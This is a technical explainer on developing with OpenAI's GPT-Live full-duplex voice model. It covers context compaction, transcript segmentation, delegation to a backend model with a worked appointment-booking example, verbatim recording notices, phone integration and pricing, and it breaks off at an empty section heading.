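OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives the limits for developers. The context window holds 128,000 tokens by default, including the developer's instructions, the text of the conversation and audio tokens that don't appear in any transcript. The system starts the replacement when a call has used more than 90% of the window (115,200 tokens by default). The replacement receives the developer's original instructions in full and up to 8,192 tokens of conversation history, which includes recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones.

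The original instructions can run to 16,384 tokens, so the new copy starts with at most about 24,600 tokens, a fifth of the window. It may lose fewer words than this suggests, because audio takes up part of the window. If the history is plain text, 8,192 tokens come to roughly 6,000 English words, or about 40 minutes of steady talk. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new copy receives any of the original audio. If it doesn't, it has the user's words but no record of how they were spoken, apart from anything the summary mentions.

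OpenAI also has not said how many tokens a minute of audio uses, so nobody outside the company can calculate when the first replacement will come. Developers can find out by experiment, because the API regularly reports what fraction of the window a call has used.

The model therefore forgets in steps. Preparing a summary doesn't change what the running copy has in its context, so a language student who mentions early in a call that her exam is in June can refer back to it for as long as that copy is running. After the switch, the new copy has the exam date only if the summary includes it. In a very long call, the summary may itself get summarized, and a small detail is lost if any of the summaries omits it.

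Instructions that a developer adds during a call stay in the history through compaction, according to OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket* reference. OpenAI does not promise this for factual notes or for anything the user says, and it tells developers to keep confirmed actions and important details in their own software. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* guide likewise warns that an appointment assistant's conversation history is no substitute for a booking record. An agent that relied on the model's memory might offer a caller on a long call a slot she had already turned down.

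### Cutting overlapping speech into messages

The voice model works with continuous sound, but much of ChatGPT is still built around messages. The chat history shows them, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems use them. A server therefore has to divide the conversation into messages afterward, even when two voices overlap.

According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor as the audio arrives, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its text, timing and even speaker can change as more speech comes in. When one speaker has held the floor long enough for the server to be confident about who was talking, it makes the message final.

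When the woman outside the pharmacy says "Is the pharmacy on", a provisional message appears under her name. She pauses, the model murmurs "mhmm", and she says "King Street open on Sunday?" over the end of it. OpenAI's server can leave out the "mhmm" and extend her existing message. A server that started a new message at every change of voice would produce three messages and split her question in two. If the model had instead interrupted with "Do you mean the one by the station?", that would often deserve its own message.

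If the server finalizes the transcript too early, it produces fragments in the wrong order, and if it waits too long, it delays the transcript and every feature that relies on it. OpenAI keeps both a provisional and a final version. The chat window can correct text already on the screen, so it shows the provisional version, while the analytics logs take only the final one. Choosing when to finalize is a compromise similar to setting the silence threshold in a turn-based system, but a mistake only makes the transcript untidy for a moment instead of interrupting the user.

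Developers who use the API have to do this sorting themselves. They receive each speaker's words in fragments, with approximate start and end times. In OpenAI's example, the fragment "What is" runs from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds into the session. Fragments can arrive unevenly, and a gap between two of them may come from a slow network rather than a silent caller. OpenAI suggests a separate caption for each speaker, so that "I'd like" can grow into "I'd like to change my booking" while the assistant's "Sure" appears beside it.

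### Does the model report the end of a turn?

OpenAI's developer guides describe no signal that marks the end of a turn, although in September the company promised developers native turn detection and explicit turn boundaries, which suggests that the API sends one. The transcript fragments come with no event that marks a completed turn, and the migration guide says that no event marks the end of the model's spoken responses either. OpenAI's API changelog lists no such addition through November 5.

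Two companies that make software for building voice agents work out the turn boundaries in different ways. LiveKit says in its documentation that the model controls turn detection but doesn't mark the boundaries, so LiveKit calculates them from the sound. It counts each continuous stretch of the model's speech as one turn, ignoring pauses shorter than about half a second. Pipecat's *OpenAI GPT-Live* page describes inferring the boundaries of the user's turns from the stream of transcript fragments.

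OpenAI probably uses "turn detection" to mean different things in the announcement and the guides. GPT-Live-1 has to detect when a user has finished so that it can time its replies, but the API doesn't report this. Developers can still build software around turns, as OpenAI promised in the announcement, but they have to estimate the boundaries from timestamps or volume, so "explicit" was a poor word for them. OpenAI may instead have planned a signal and left it out of the released version, but nothing in the documentation suggests that.

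An estimate of when a turn ends is good enough for most purposes, because the conversation no longer depends on it. LiveKit's half-second rule resembles the old silence detector, but a mistake only splits one remark into two log entries. The missing signal matters more when software has to act at the end of a turn, for instance by entering an order once the caller has finished listing dishes. Since October 15, developers have been able to use a small, fast model to answer set questions about the conversation as new transcript fragments arrive. They could presumably ask it whether the caller sounds finished.

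The API also leaves the developer's software to work out how much of a reply the user heard. The server can finish generating a sentence while the user's phone still has a second of it left to play. LiveKit warns that if the developer's software cuts off playback at that point, the whole sentence stays in the model's context, and nobody can edit that context. If the phone plays "The pharmacy is open on Sunday" but stops before "but only until noon", the model may later refer to the noon closing as if the user had heard about it.

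### The silent test

Before GPT-Live spoke to any ChatGPT users, OpenAI ran it on their calls in what Uberti and Malkani call a silent test. The company sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to both Advanced Voice Mode, which answered the user as usual, and the new system, whose output nobody heard. Real traffic included conditions that artificial tests tend to leave out, such as old phones, bad connections, very long calls and users far from a data center.

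The test was better suited to finding faults in the streaming system than in the conversation. People in those sessions were responding to Advanced Voice Mode, so the test couldn't show how they would react if GPT-Live said "mhmm" or interrupted them.

It did find many faults in the system. OpenAI had measured capacity mainly by how much work its GPUs, the chips that run the model, could handle. Under real load, a supporting component reached its limit sooner than OpenAI had expected from its load tests, and requests piled up behind it. Such a backlog is especially harmful for voice traffic because every open call keeps sending frames. Suppose a component can process 1,000 frames a second and receives 1,010. After one minute, 600 frames are waiting, and every new frame is 0.6 seconds late. The backlog keeps growing until some callers hang up. OpenAI began to measure capacity by how many simultaneous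 calls the system could carry with every frame on time.

Distance affected delay more than the engineers had expected. A call that went to a faraway data center could be delayed at several points, both during startup and while the audio was streaming. Moving the model closer to users helped, but a distant supporting service could still slow the call. OpenAI then began testing each new version of the model together with the rules that decide which region handles a call, and measuring delay separately by user location.

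Other faults took time to appear, so short load tests had rarely revealed them. Long calls strained memory and storage. When users reconnected after losing their connection, the system had to restore a conversation it might already have compacted. Hanging up also caused problems, because the two sides sometimes carried out the steps for closing a call in an order the software didn't expect.

The monitoring also had problems. Some measurements combined delays with different causes, and some dashboards showed averages that hid failing servers. If one server in a hundred drops half its frames, the average loss is only 0.5%, but the calls on that server are unusable. The engineers also found that the settings on some live systems no longer matched the ones they had tested. They added more detailed measurements, checks against settings known to work, and controls to quickly shut off one part of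 the system while the rest kept running. Uberti and Malkani don't say how many sessions the test covered, how long it lasted or what delays it measured.

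## Passing work to a second model

GPT-Live-1 can pass a job to a second model and keep talking, which OpenAI calls delegation. The backend, which receives the job, can be a language model, an agent or an ordinary program.

GPT-Realtime-2.1, the turn-based model, calls tools itself, choosing from a list of functions in the developer's own code. OpenAI's migration guide gives the example of an appointment assistant with two functions, `check_availability` and `book_appointment`. When a caller asks for Thursday, GPT-Realtime-2.1 picks `check_availability` and fills in the date. GPT-Live-1 only passes the request to the backend, which picks the function and fills in the date. The application runs the function in either case, so a developer who switches models can keep the booking code.

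### Why separate talking from thinking

Uberti and Malkani describe the design as separating "talking" from deeper "thinking". The argument for it is that a reply must start in under a second, hard reasoning and tool use take longer, and the voice must not stall in the meantime. If all of this is true, one part of the system should talk while another works.

A reply has to start quickly, but it can start with a holding phrase, as when a receptionist says "let me look" and gives the answer three seconds later. *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at NVIDIA that works this way. When it needed a tool, it said a holding phrase within about 0.8 seconds. Its median time to a real answer was 2.80 seconds with a smaller backend and 3.14 with a larger one. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice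 model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so they count the whole trip to the backend as part of the system's response time.

In its tests of customer-service tasks, *SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for each run of the backend model. Checking a slot takes at least two runs, one to choose the function and one to read its result, so the caller waits three to five seconds. Many requests don't need the backend. SALMONN-duo's voice model passed 16% of the questions to it in an easy general-knowledge test and 61% in a test that required combining several facts.

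The premise about stalling is true, but it doesn't show that a second model is needed. A single model can request a function and keep talking while the application runs it, as OpenAI's turn-based GPT-Realtime already can. A voice model can also still go silent when a second model does the work. The NVIDIA voice model says its holding phrase and then stays silent until the result arrives.

A better reason for the split is that it keeps the voice model small. At 12.5 steps a second, the rate of several published full-duplex models, a ten-minute call takes 7,500 steps, whether or not anyone is speaking. If the developer enlarges the model to handle one hard question, every step requires more computation, and the model may no longer finish each one in time. Yu and colleagues make this argument. Hu and colleagues add that a model that processes sound has less capacity left for facts, instructions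 and tool use than a text model of the same size.

In *Duopra*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection that one model can do both jobs. They trained a full-duplex model both to call functions itself and to write requests to a backend. On 100 recorded spoken requests, it completed 47.7% when it called the functions itself and 44.7% or 49.3% when it delegated, depending on the backend. When it had both options, it almost never delegated.

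The second model therefore added little on these requests. But two thirds of them needed only one function call and none needed more than three, so the test is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning, where a large backend should help most. The trained model also produced no backchannels in the tests, so combining the two jobs may have reduced its conversational ability.

The Duopra experiments also show how much a two-part system still depends on its voice model. Before the training, the base model handed work to its backend in only 11% of sessions and completed 4.7% of the requests. Even a perfect backend could not have raised the completion rate above 11%, because it would never have received the other requests. Chen and colleagues call this limit the hand-off ceiling. A developer who connects GPT-Live-1 to a better backend faces the same kind of limit, though the Duopra paper does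 not show how high it is for OpenAI's model.

### An appointment that changes partway

In OpenAI's guide, an assistant called Rowan takes bookings for Northstar Repairs. Suppose a caller asks for a Thursday booking, then switches to Friday while the backend is still looking. The table shows what each part of the system has at each step when the developer runs the backend.

| What happens | Voice model | Application | Backend |
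|---|---|---|---|
| The caller asks, "Do you have anything on Thursday?" | The sound of the request and a plain description of what the backend can do | Pieces of the transcript and a task record: Thursday, version 1, nothing confirmed | Nothing yet |
| The voice model delegates | No slots yet, so it can only say that it is checking | A notice with an ID and a time, to which it adds the transcript and the task record | Thursday, the caller's time zone and the booking rules |
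| The caller says, "Actually, Friday instead" | The correction, which it also delegates | Friday, version 2, with any Thursday confirmation cleared | Thursday, until the application sends the correction |
| The Thursday lookup finds a free slot at 2 p.m. | Nothing about that slot | A version 1 result, which it discards | Thursday's slots, and Friday as the new request |
| The Friday lookup finds a free slot at 10 a.m. | The Friday slot, which it offers to the caller | A version 2 result, with nothing booked | Friday's slots |
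| The caller accepts | The acceptance, and later the confirmed booking | A confirmed slot, which it checks against the current request before booking | The outcome of the booking |

The application records the version number when it starts the backend and compares it with the current one when the result comes back. Without that check, the caller could ask for Friday and then hear that Thursday at two is free. If she said "yes, fine", she might be accepting the wrong day.

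Checking the version at the end stops the voice model from announcing an outdated result, but it can't undo a booking. So the application has to compare the date, the slot and the caller's confirmation with the current request before it books anything. If the Thursday booking has already gone through, the application has to deal with it before making another. If the booking system's reply gets lost and the application simply tries again, the caller may have two appointments.

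The developer also decides what happens to the Thursday lookup. The application can try to cancel it, change it to Friday or let it finish and ignore the result. Rowan shouldn't tell the caller that the lookup has been canceled until the application has confirmed the cancellation.

OpenAI advises against using keyword rules to interpret the caller's answers. "Yes" can confirm a slot, acknowledge a question or refer to something Rowan suggested earlier, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. The backend model should make that judgment, while the application blocks any booking without a confirmation.

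### Dividing the prompt

Rowan's original prompt, written for a single voice model, mixes manners with procedure. It covers the greeting and tone of voice as well as the steps for making a booking. OpenAI's guide divides it as follows:

| Original instruction | Voice model's prompt | Backend's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Be Rowan, speak English calmly and briefly, and open with a set greeting | Kept | Left out |
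| Make brief listening sounds and stop when interrupted | Kept | Left out |
| Ask for a missing date or time zone, then check availability | Replaced by "delegate when the caller gives or corrects a detail" | Kept, with the function's name |
| Offer only slots that the lookup returned | Kept | Kept |
| Have the caller confirm the exact slot before booking | Replaced by "delegate the confirmation" | Kept |
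| After a change, drop the old confirmation and check again | Replaced by "delegate the correction" | Kept |
| Announce a booking only once it has succeeded | Kept | Kept |
| If the outcome is unclear, don't retry automatically | Replaced by "say it is unconfirmed" | Kept |

The voice model's prompt describes the backend's abilities in ordinary words, such as "check available times and book appointments", and leaves out the function names. Some rules appear in both prompts because either model could break them. For example, the backend could return an appointment time that doesn't exist, and the voice model could make one up while it waits for the backend.

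The prompt also needs to tell the voice model how to request help. The sample prompt in the migration guide tells it to "delegate to the backend", but OpenAI's prompting guide says that developers using GPT-Live-1 should instead tell it to generate a specific marker. Anyone who copies the sample should probably change that wording, because the marker is what starts the work. If the model says "I'm checking that" without generating the marker, the caller will wait for a lookup that never began.

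Ending a call poses a similar problem, because the line stays open after Rowan says goodbye. To end the call, the developer has to give the backend a function that hangs up and tell the voice model to delegate the request.

### Who runs the backend

Developers can let OpenAI run the backend or run it themselves. OpenAI calls the first option Responses delegation, after the Responses API, its interface for text models and their tools. In this option, the developer chooses a backend model and supplies its instructions and tools. When the voice model delegates, OpenAI sends the backend model the relevant part of the conversation and passes its answer back to the voice model.

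According to OpenAI's guide to delegation, hosted tools such as web search run automatically in this mode. The developer's own functions take more steps:

1. The backend sends the application the name of the function, such as `check_availability`, and the date to check.
2. The application checks that the caller is allowed to do this and runs the function.
3. The application returns the result.
4. The application sends a separate command telling the backend to continue.

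A developer who forgets the last step will find the backend waiting with the answer already in hand.

In client delegation, the developer's application runs the backend. The voice model's request arrives as a short notice containing an ID, a time and a label for the kind of backend. The notice doesn't include the caller's words or a description of the task, so the application has to work out what the caller wants from the transcript. The notice may arrive before the caller's sentence is fully transcribed. If the transcript has only "Actually," so far, the application should wait for the rest or have Rowan ask the caller.

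OpenAI doesn't explain why it left the task out of the notice, but other designs suggest a reason. In SALMONN-duo, the voice model also decides only whether to delegate, and the backend works out what the user wants from a snapshot of the conversation. Because the voice model doesn't have to write out the request, it can delegate quickly and can't misstate what the user asked for.

Duopra's voice model writes the request, or the function call, itself. After training, its most common function-calling error was choosing the right functions but giving a wrong value. In one case, it wrote a zero in place of the letter O in an order ID.

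A transcript can contain the same mistake, so OpenAI recommends sending anything the caller types, such as an order number, directly to the backend. Photos also go to the backend, which returns a description in words.

OpenAI recommends starting with Responses delegation, which takes less work. It suggests client delegation for developers who already have an agent or need to check results before the voice model receives them. In Rowan's case, Responses delegation can put the backend's answer directly into the conversation, so the application can't hold back an outdated Thursday slot once the backend has answered. It has to act earlier, when the backend requests the function call. If the caller has already switched to Friday, the application can skip the lookup and return a result that includes the reason.

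The delegation mode is fixed for the session. If the developer doesn't set it, OpenAI's API uses client delegation and LiveKit's plugin uses Responses delegation.

### Sending text to the voice model

During a call, the application can send the voice model three kinds of text:

- Instructions change how the voice model behaves. If the application blocks a request to alter someone else's booking, it can tell Rowan to stop discussing it and explain briefly that it can't help. Such a message can interrupt Rowan mid-sentence.
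- Silent context gives it facts without asking it to speak. For example, the application can report that it is checking Friday and has booked nothing.
- Content to be spoken gives it something to tell the caller, such as a confirmed time. The voice model usually puts this in its own words.

Each message can hold up to 500 tokens, or roughly 375 English words. That many words would take about two and a half minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace, so answers should rarely exceed the limit. However, the limit does prevent developers from pasting in a booking system's entire output.

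The voice model doesn't speak when silent context arrives, but it can use that context later. If the caller asks, "Are you still there?", Rowan can say that the Friday lookup is still running. The voice model may repeat anything it has received, so OpenAI tells developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of all three kinds of message.

OpenAI sends the application an acknowledgment for each message when it estimates that the whole text has reached the model, whether or not Rowan has said anything. It also warns that the model may respond before using all of the text. This suggests that the text enters gradually, alongside the audio. SALMONN-duo works that way, taking in 100 tokens of backend text every 80 milliseconds, so a 500-token message would take 0.4 seconds.

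The system also requests a short spoken acknowledgment when the voice model delegates in client mode. To prevent this, a developer can set a delay, for example 800 milliseconds, and send an empty piece of silent context before the delay ends. The empty context cancels all pending acknowledgments in the session, including those for other tasks. The voice model may still speak for other reasons.

### Getting the answer back sooner

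Suppose the backend takes 0.5 seconds to process its instructions and the conversation, 0.8 seconds to choose a function and 0.7 seconds to compose the answer, and the booking system takes 1 second to respond. The caller would then wait 3 seconds for the available times.

Uberti and Malkani explain that when a ChatGPT voice session starts, the server also opens a session with the backend model and has it process the initial conversation before anyone makes a request. In the example, this would cut the wait to about 2.5 seconds. The backend session stays open for the rest of the call, and later requests go to the same place where possible, so the model can reuse what it has already processed. OpenAI also adjusted how long the backend model reasons, how much it writes and how many exchanges it has with its tools.

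Developers who choose Responses delegation get a similar benefit, since OpenAI keeps the connection to the backend open and prepares its settings in advance. With client delegation, they have to do this themselves. In either mode, developers can run independent lookups at the same time. If Rowan needs to check two repair shops and each lookup takes a second, the caller waits one second instead of two. The backend's findings can also go straight to the voice model, without another model rewriting them for speech.

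None of this speeds up a slow booking system, so OpenAI suggests starting some work before the voice model delegates. The application can read the transcript as it arrives and start checking availability for Thursday as soon as that word appears. If the caller then switches to Friday, the lookup is wasted but does no harm. Starting a booking this way would be reckless, because the caller hasn't agreed to anything.

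### Failures between the two models

Interrupting the voice model doesn't cancel backend work, and neither does muting the caller's microphone. If the caller says "wait" just as the application submits the booking, Rowan may go quiet and the booking may go through anyway. The voice model only has to fall silent when the caller says "stop talking", but "cancel my booking" requires the backend to act.

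The opposite failure occurs when the work succeeds but the caller doesn't find out. Suppose Rowan begins, "You're booked for Friday at …" and the caller talks over the time. The booking record is correct, but she still doesn't know when to come. OpenAI therefore advises developers to check the booking record separately from the audio the caller received.

Errors in the transcript can also mislead the backend even when the voice model understood the caller. When Hu and colleagues switched their system to a separate, more accurate speech-to-text program, the system's average score on a function-calling test rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. On the part of the test that required choosing among several functions and making several calls, the score rose from 55.1% to 61.1%. The switch added a median of 0.3 seconds per turn. Yu and colleagues mostly gave SALMONN-duo's backend perfect transcripts, so their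 results largely exclude the effect of such errors.

Delegating work to a backend model brings back a weakness of the old cascade, which is that a transcript leaves out the caller's tone. A caller who sighs "fine, Friday" may be close to hanging up, but even a perfect transcript shows the backend only that she accepted. The voice model can still respond to the sigh.

This becomes a practical problem when a call reaches voicemail. The voice model hears the beep, but nothing automatically sends that sound to the backend. One setup OpenAI suggests trying runs a turn-based Realtime session alongside GPT-Live-1 for part of the call and sends it a copy of the audio. That session has to detect both that a machine has answered and that it has started recording. If Rowan starts speaking as soon as the session detects a voicemail greeting, the recording misses the start of the message. The setup also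 has to handle a person picking up partway through.

Results can also return while the caller is speaking. For example, a caller waiting for a slot may be asking whether the shop repairs toasters when the slot comes back. SALMONN-duo was trained for this on customer-service conversations with extra questions inserted. It gave its answers in the intended order 88% of the time, up from 82% before the last stage of training.

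### How published designs divide the work

Hu and colleagues noted in September 2026 that it was unclear how GPT-Live signals a delegation. This is partly answered in OpenAI's prompting guide, which describes the marker for developers. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model to use the marker and take in the results, but several research groups have described how their own systems do this.

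In the NVIDIA system, the voice model produces text, which a separate program speaks. Asked "What is the weather in New York?", it goes through these steps:

1. About 0.64 seconds after the question ends, the voice model generates a delegation token. The researchers made this slower than an ordinary reply, which starts after 0.32 seconds, so that the model would delegate more reliably.
2. It says something like "Give me a moment" for about a second. This also gives the speech-to-text program time to finish.
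3. The system sends the transcript to the backend, which calls whatever tools it needs and writes an answer in ordinary language.
4. The system inserts this answer into the voice model's text stream, and the voice model repeats it word for word.

In this test, the backend started about 1.6 seconds after the question ended, which probably explains much of the wait for a real answer. The researchers also inserted the answer only once it was complete and made no special effort to reduce the delay. GPT-Realtime-2, which picks functions itself, took 1.65 seconds in the same test.

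The NVIDIA voice model delegated in 92 to 97% of the cases that needed a tool. That rate may be too low for a long job. If a task needed seven separate delegations and the model had a 95% chance of making each one, it would make all seven only about 70% of the time. One delegation can cover several tool calls, so the actual failure rate may be lower.

The system also correctly made no tool call in 81% of the cases where none of the available tools fitted. That figure is partly due to the backend, which can answer in words when the voice model delegates by mistake. But learning to delegate made the voice model more likely to talk during natural pauses. It started talking in 68% of them, compared with 53% for a version trained without the tool examples.

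*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes Gander, a system from Tencent and several universities that also takes video input. Its voice model, the Cerebellum, decides once a second whether to listen, speak or break off. Its backend, the Brain, is a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Codex, used without further training. A third part, the runtime, keeps track of tasks and carries messages between the other two.

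The Cerebellum controls tasks with three commands. In Rowan's case, `task_start` would begin the Thursday lookup, and `task_send` would pass on the change to Friday. A variant of `task_send` would let the caller ask a side question without disturbing the lookup. `task_resolve` would cancel the task, or approve or refuse an action that needs permission. OpenAI leaves most of this bookkeeping to the developer's application.

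The Brain receives a transcript of what the user said and the last relevant video frames. The runtime ties each command to the user's own words, so a bad paraphrase by the Cerebellum can't change the task. In the simpler "lean" mode, the runtime carries out commands directly. In "coordinator" mode, another model first sets how much reasoning the Brain should do and what it may do, which allows more control but takes longer. The Cerebellum's context covers only about the last two minutes, but the Brain can look up earlier parts of the task.

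| System | What the voice model produces to delegate | What the backend receives | How the result reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | A special marker | Context chosen by OpenAI or by the developer's application | The voice model usually paraphrases it |
| NVIDIA's system | A token, then a holding phrase | A transcript of the user's turn | The voice model repeats it word for word |
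| SALMONN-duo | A token at the start of its reply | A text snapshot of the conversation | The voice model works it into the conversation |
| Gander | One of three task commands | A transcript and recent video frames | The voice model summarizes it |
| Duopra | A function call with a written request | The voice model's request | The voice model answers from it |

A two-model system loses some of the second model's ability, whatever passes between them. Gander's Brain completed 52% of the tasks in one benchmark when it worked directly from transcripts, but the whole system completed 40%. Ji and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor decisions about when to delegate and how much from errors in producing and transcribing the spoken answer.

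SALMONN-duo's results help to separate failures to delegate from errors in relaying the backend's answers. To decide which training questions the voice model should delegate, its designers had the underlying language model answer each one several times. They then rewarded the voice model more for answering correctly itself than for getting a correct answer from the backend. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it delegated a quarter of the time and got 80% right, while GPT-4o, its backend, got 93% right. When an earlier version was forced to delegate, its answers agreed with the backend's 98.6% of the time. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from questions that the voice model answered itself but should have delegated.

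Delegating every turn would avoid such mistakes, but it can use the backend unnecessarily. In customer-service tasks, SALMONN-duo's backend used no tool in 29% of cases when it handled every turn. After further training, the voice model delegated 63% of its turns and completed 64% of tasks, compared with 65% when it delegated every turn.

Developers using GPT-Live-1 can influence this choice more simply, through the delegation rules in the prompt. OpenAI advises testing those rules on requests that need the backend, ordinary remarks that don't, and corrections to work already under way.

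## What developers can control and what a call costs

Developers steer GPT-Live-1 mainly through written instructions. An instruction makes the model likely to say a particular sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that the caller will hear it. This rarely matters. The caller learns the same thing whether Rowan, the booking assistant at Northstar Repairs, says "Friday at ten works" or "I have ten o'clock on Friday". But it does matter if Northstar records its calls and has to tell every caller so in fixed words.

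### The recording notice

When the model must say a notice word for word, OpenAI suggests sending an instruction once the session has started. In its example, the developer tells the model to say "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes" exactly and in full before responding to the caller. If the developer sends the notice as ordinary content to be spoken, the model may paraphrase it.

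The API then acknowledges the instruction, which means only that the text has probably reached the model. The model may still leave out "and training". The caller may interrupt it by saying "hello?", or OpenAI's moderation may cut off the audio. Even if the model generates every word, the connection may drop before the caller's phone plays them. In each case, Northstar's log would show an accepted instruction, although the caller never heard the full notice. Northstar could find a missing word in the transcript but not a playback failure, so OpenAI tells developers to check both the generated audio and its playback before they mark a notice as delivered.

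Greetings are unreliable in the same way. OpenAI recommends giving the model its greeting twice, once in the startup history and again after the session starts. Even then, the model may reword it, add to it or stay silent.

Where the wording has to be exact, OpenAI's solution is a recording that someone has checked in advance. A developer whose own software plays the audio can hold back the model's voice while the recording plays. The API also has a command that plays a clip through the session. According to OpenAI, it works like this:

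1. The application sends the whole clip, which can last up to 30 seconds.
2. The system checks that the clip is valid, then interrupts the model and mutes the caller's input.
3. The clip plays while the model is paused. The system discards anything the caller says and rejects any new instructions from the application.
4. The system reports when the server has finished playing the clip, though this doesn't show exactly when the caller heard the end.

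The developer should then tell the model what the clip said, so that Rowan doesn't repeat it.

This certainty requires the conversation to stop being full duplex for a few seconds. If the caller says "I'd rather you didn't record me" while the notice is playing, the model never receives it. Playing the notice at the start of the call reduces this risk, since she has less to respond to.

The clip may also sound different from the rest of the call. A developer could probably avoid this by having GPT-Live-1 read the notice in a test session and reusing the audio, because OpenAI's stored recordings keep the model's voice in a separate channel. But the clip would still have the same tone for every caller, even one who was very upset.

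### Checking speech before it plays

A developer can't record a sentence in advance if its content depends on the call, as when it quotes a price. According to OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, most applications only need to check the transcript while the conversation continues. If Rowan quotes a price that isn't in the booking system, the application can block the booking and tell the model to correct itself, but the caller will already have heard the wrong price.

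A stricter method is to hold back the model's audio until it passes a check. The developer has to divide the speech into segments, usually at pauses, and add a silence detector to do this, because OpenAI doesn't supply one. Full duplex was meant to remove the need for a silence detector on the caller's audio, but this method needs one on the model's.

The method also delays replies. Suppose Rowan's sentence lasts 3 seconds and arrives at speaking speed, the detector takes another 0.5 seconds to detect that it has ended, and the check takes 0.3 seconds. The caller then hears the first word 3.8 seconds after the model produced it. A rejected sentence stays in the model's context, like any other speech the caller didn't hear.

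### What changes during a call and what stays fixed

Developers can use the prompt to steer the agent's tone, pace and backchannels. They can also steer how it responds to interruptions, but less precisely. OpenAI says the model also supports keyword biasing, which makes it more likely to recognize words the developer expects, such as street names.

Other settings have to be right before the call begins:

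| Setting | Can the developer change it during the call? |
|---|---|
| Voice model | No |
| Voice | No |
| Who runs the backend (delegation mode) | No |
| Whether OpenAI stores the session | No |
| Original instructions | No, but the developer can add new ones |
| Earlier conversation supplied at the start | No, but the developer can add context |
| Backend settings, if OpenAI runs the backend | Yes, those that OpenAI supports |

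If a caller turns out to speak French, Rowan can answer in French but can't switch to one of the French voices. To change the voice, the developer would have to start a new session and supply the conversation so far. GPT-Live-1.1 should reduce the need for this, since 自由時報 reports that it keeps its accent and voice more consistent when it switches languages.

The turn-based API gives developers more control here. They can replace a GPT-Realtime model's instructions during a call and delete individual messages from its history.

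### What developers lose when they give up turns

Developers using the turn-based API can turn off automatic replies and request each one themselves. In a quiz game, for example, the host can stay silent until a player presses a button. GPT-Live-1 has no equivalent command, because the model controls when it speaks. An application can send it something to say, but the model may not say it. `response.create` may mislead developers who switch, because it triggers a spoken reply in the turn-based API, but in GPT-Live it only signals the backend to continue its work.

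Unlike the turn-based API, GPT-Live-1 doesn't send an event when each spoken reply ends, so it's harder to know when to hang up. If Rowan says "See you on Friday at ten" and the application ends the call too soon, the caller may miss the time. If she is using an app on her phone, the app can check whether its audio player has finished. On an ordinary phone call, the developer's server can receive a copy of the model's speech with timestamps, but these don't show when she heard it, so the developer probably has to allow extra time before ending the call.

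These gaps require extra code. In a testimonial OpenAI chose for its launch, the medical-booking company said it had removed 23,000 lines, but it was replacing a cascade, so its result may not apply to developers who already use a turn-based model. If the 80% simplification it reported also refers to lines, its code went from about 28,750 lines to 5,750. A developer moving from GPT-Realtime-2.1 has no cascade to remove and has to add code for tracking playback and grouping transcripts, so the program could grow.

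### Voices and phone lines

OpenAI lists 21 voices for developers in addition to the default, Marin. Ten speak English, with Australian, British, Irish, Filipino, Southern US and other North American accents. Two speak Brazilian Portuguese, and OpenAI added the other nine in October. OpenAI labels 17 as natural and four as generated. It advises developers to test a voice with the languages and pronunciations they need.

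Developers can also create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm older man with a slight Scottish accent". Creating the voice is free, and calls that use it cost the same as other calls.

The other way to make a custom voice is to use a recording. This requires approval, presumably to prevent impersonation. At the September launch, OpenAI told companies that wanted a custom voice to ask its sales team about eligibility.

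GPT-Live-1 connects to phone lines through SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), the standard that internet phone services use to set up calls. The developer gets a phone number from a SIP provider and links it to OpenAI. When someone calls, OpenAI notifies the developer's server, which accepts the call. For outgoing calls, the server sends OpenAI a request to start the session.

The sound then travels between the phone provider and OpenAI without passing through the developer's server. To follow the call, the server opens a second connection to the same session, which OpenAI calls a sideband. Through this connection, the server receives transcripts and copies of the audio, runs the booking functions and sends instructions. It can't hold back the model's voice, so checking speech before it plays requires an additional audio relay. But the server can send the command that plays a recorded clip,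 which is particularly useful for phone agents that have to read out a notice.

### Acting before the caller has finished

The Decisions feature answers a developer's set questions during a call. OpenAI connected it to GPT-Live on October 15, according to its changelog, nine days after releasing it as a separate service. GPT-6 Luna gives the answers in a fixed format that software can use directly. OpenAI says Decisions answers ten times as fast as the Responses API.

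New text in either the caller's or the model's transcript can trigger the questions. Suppose one of Northstar's questions is whether the caller has an emergency, and a caller tells Rowan, "My washing machine is leaking all over the kitchen, and I was wondering if …" The answer could be yes as soon as the transcript contains "leaking all over the kitchen", and the application could look for a same-day slot while she is still talking. The voice model can also delegate to Decisions, and the application can request an answer at any time.

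But an unfinished sentence can be misleading. If she goes on, "… you could collect it for recycling, because I've bought a new one", she doesn't need the same-day slot. An early answer is therefore enough to start a lookup but not to make a booking.

Decisions can also use information that the voice model doesn't have. An application can add photos, customer records or function results to the questions without putting them into the voice model's context. A note that a customer has missed three appointments is safer in the questions than in that context, where Rowan could repeat it.

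### The price and the limits

OpenAI charges $0.05 per minute for GPT-Live-1, billed by the second, and charges separately for the backend. The terms are the same for GPT-Live-1.1, though OpenAI's price list now also includes a standby rate of $0.02.

OpenAI added standby when it released GPT-Live-1.1 in the API in November, and it works with either model. According to 自由時報, the developer chooses an idle time between 5 and 60 seconds. If both sides are silent for that long, the model stops computing but keeps the connection open until someone speaks.

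OpenAI limits how many sessions a customer can run at once. The limit depends on the customer's usage tier, which rises with how much the customer has bought from OpenAI. The published limits are 25 sessions for Tier 1, 50 for Tier 2, 200 for Tier 3, 300 for Tier 4 and 500 for Tier 5. Customers on the free tier can't use the model. On October 6 OpenAI replaced the five tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow, so the current limits may differ.

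With 25 sessions, an agent could handle at most 250 six-minute calls an hour if the calls came evenly. A company that answers phones for many restaurants could exceed that limit on a Friday evening and still have spare capacity for the rest of the week.

### What a six-minute call costs

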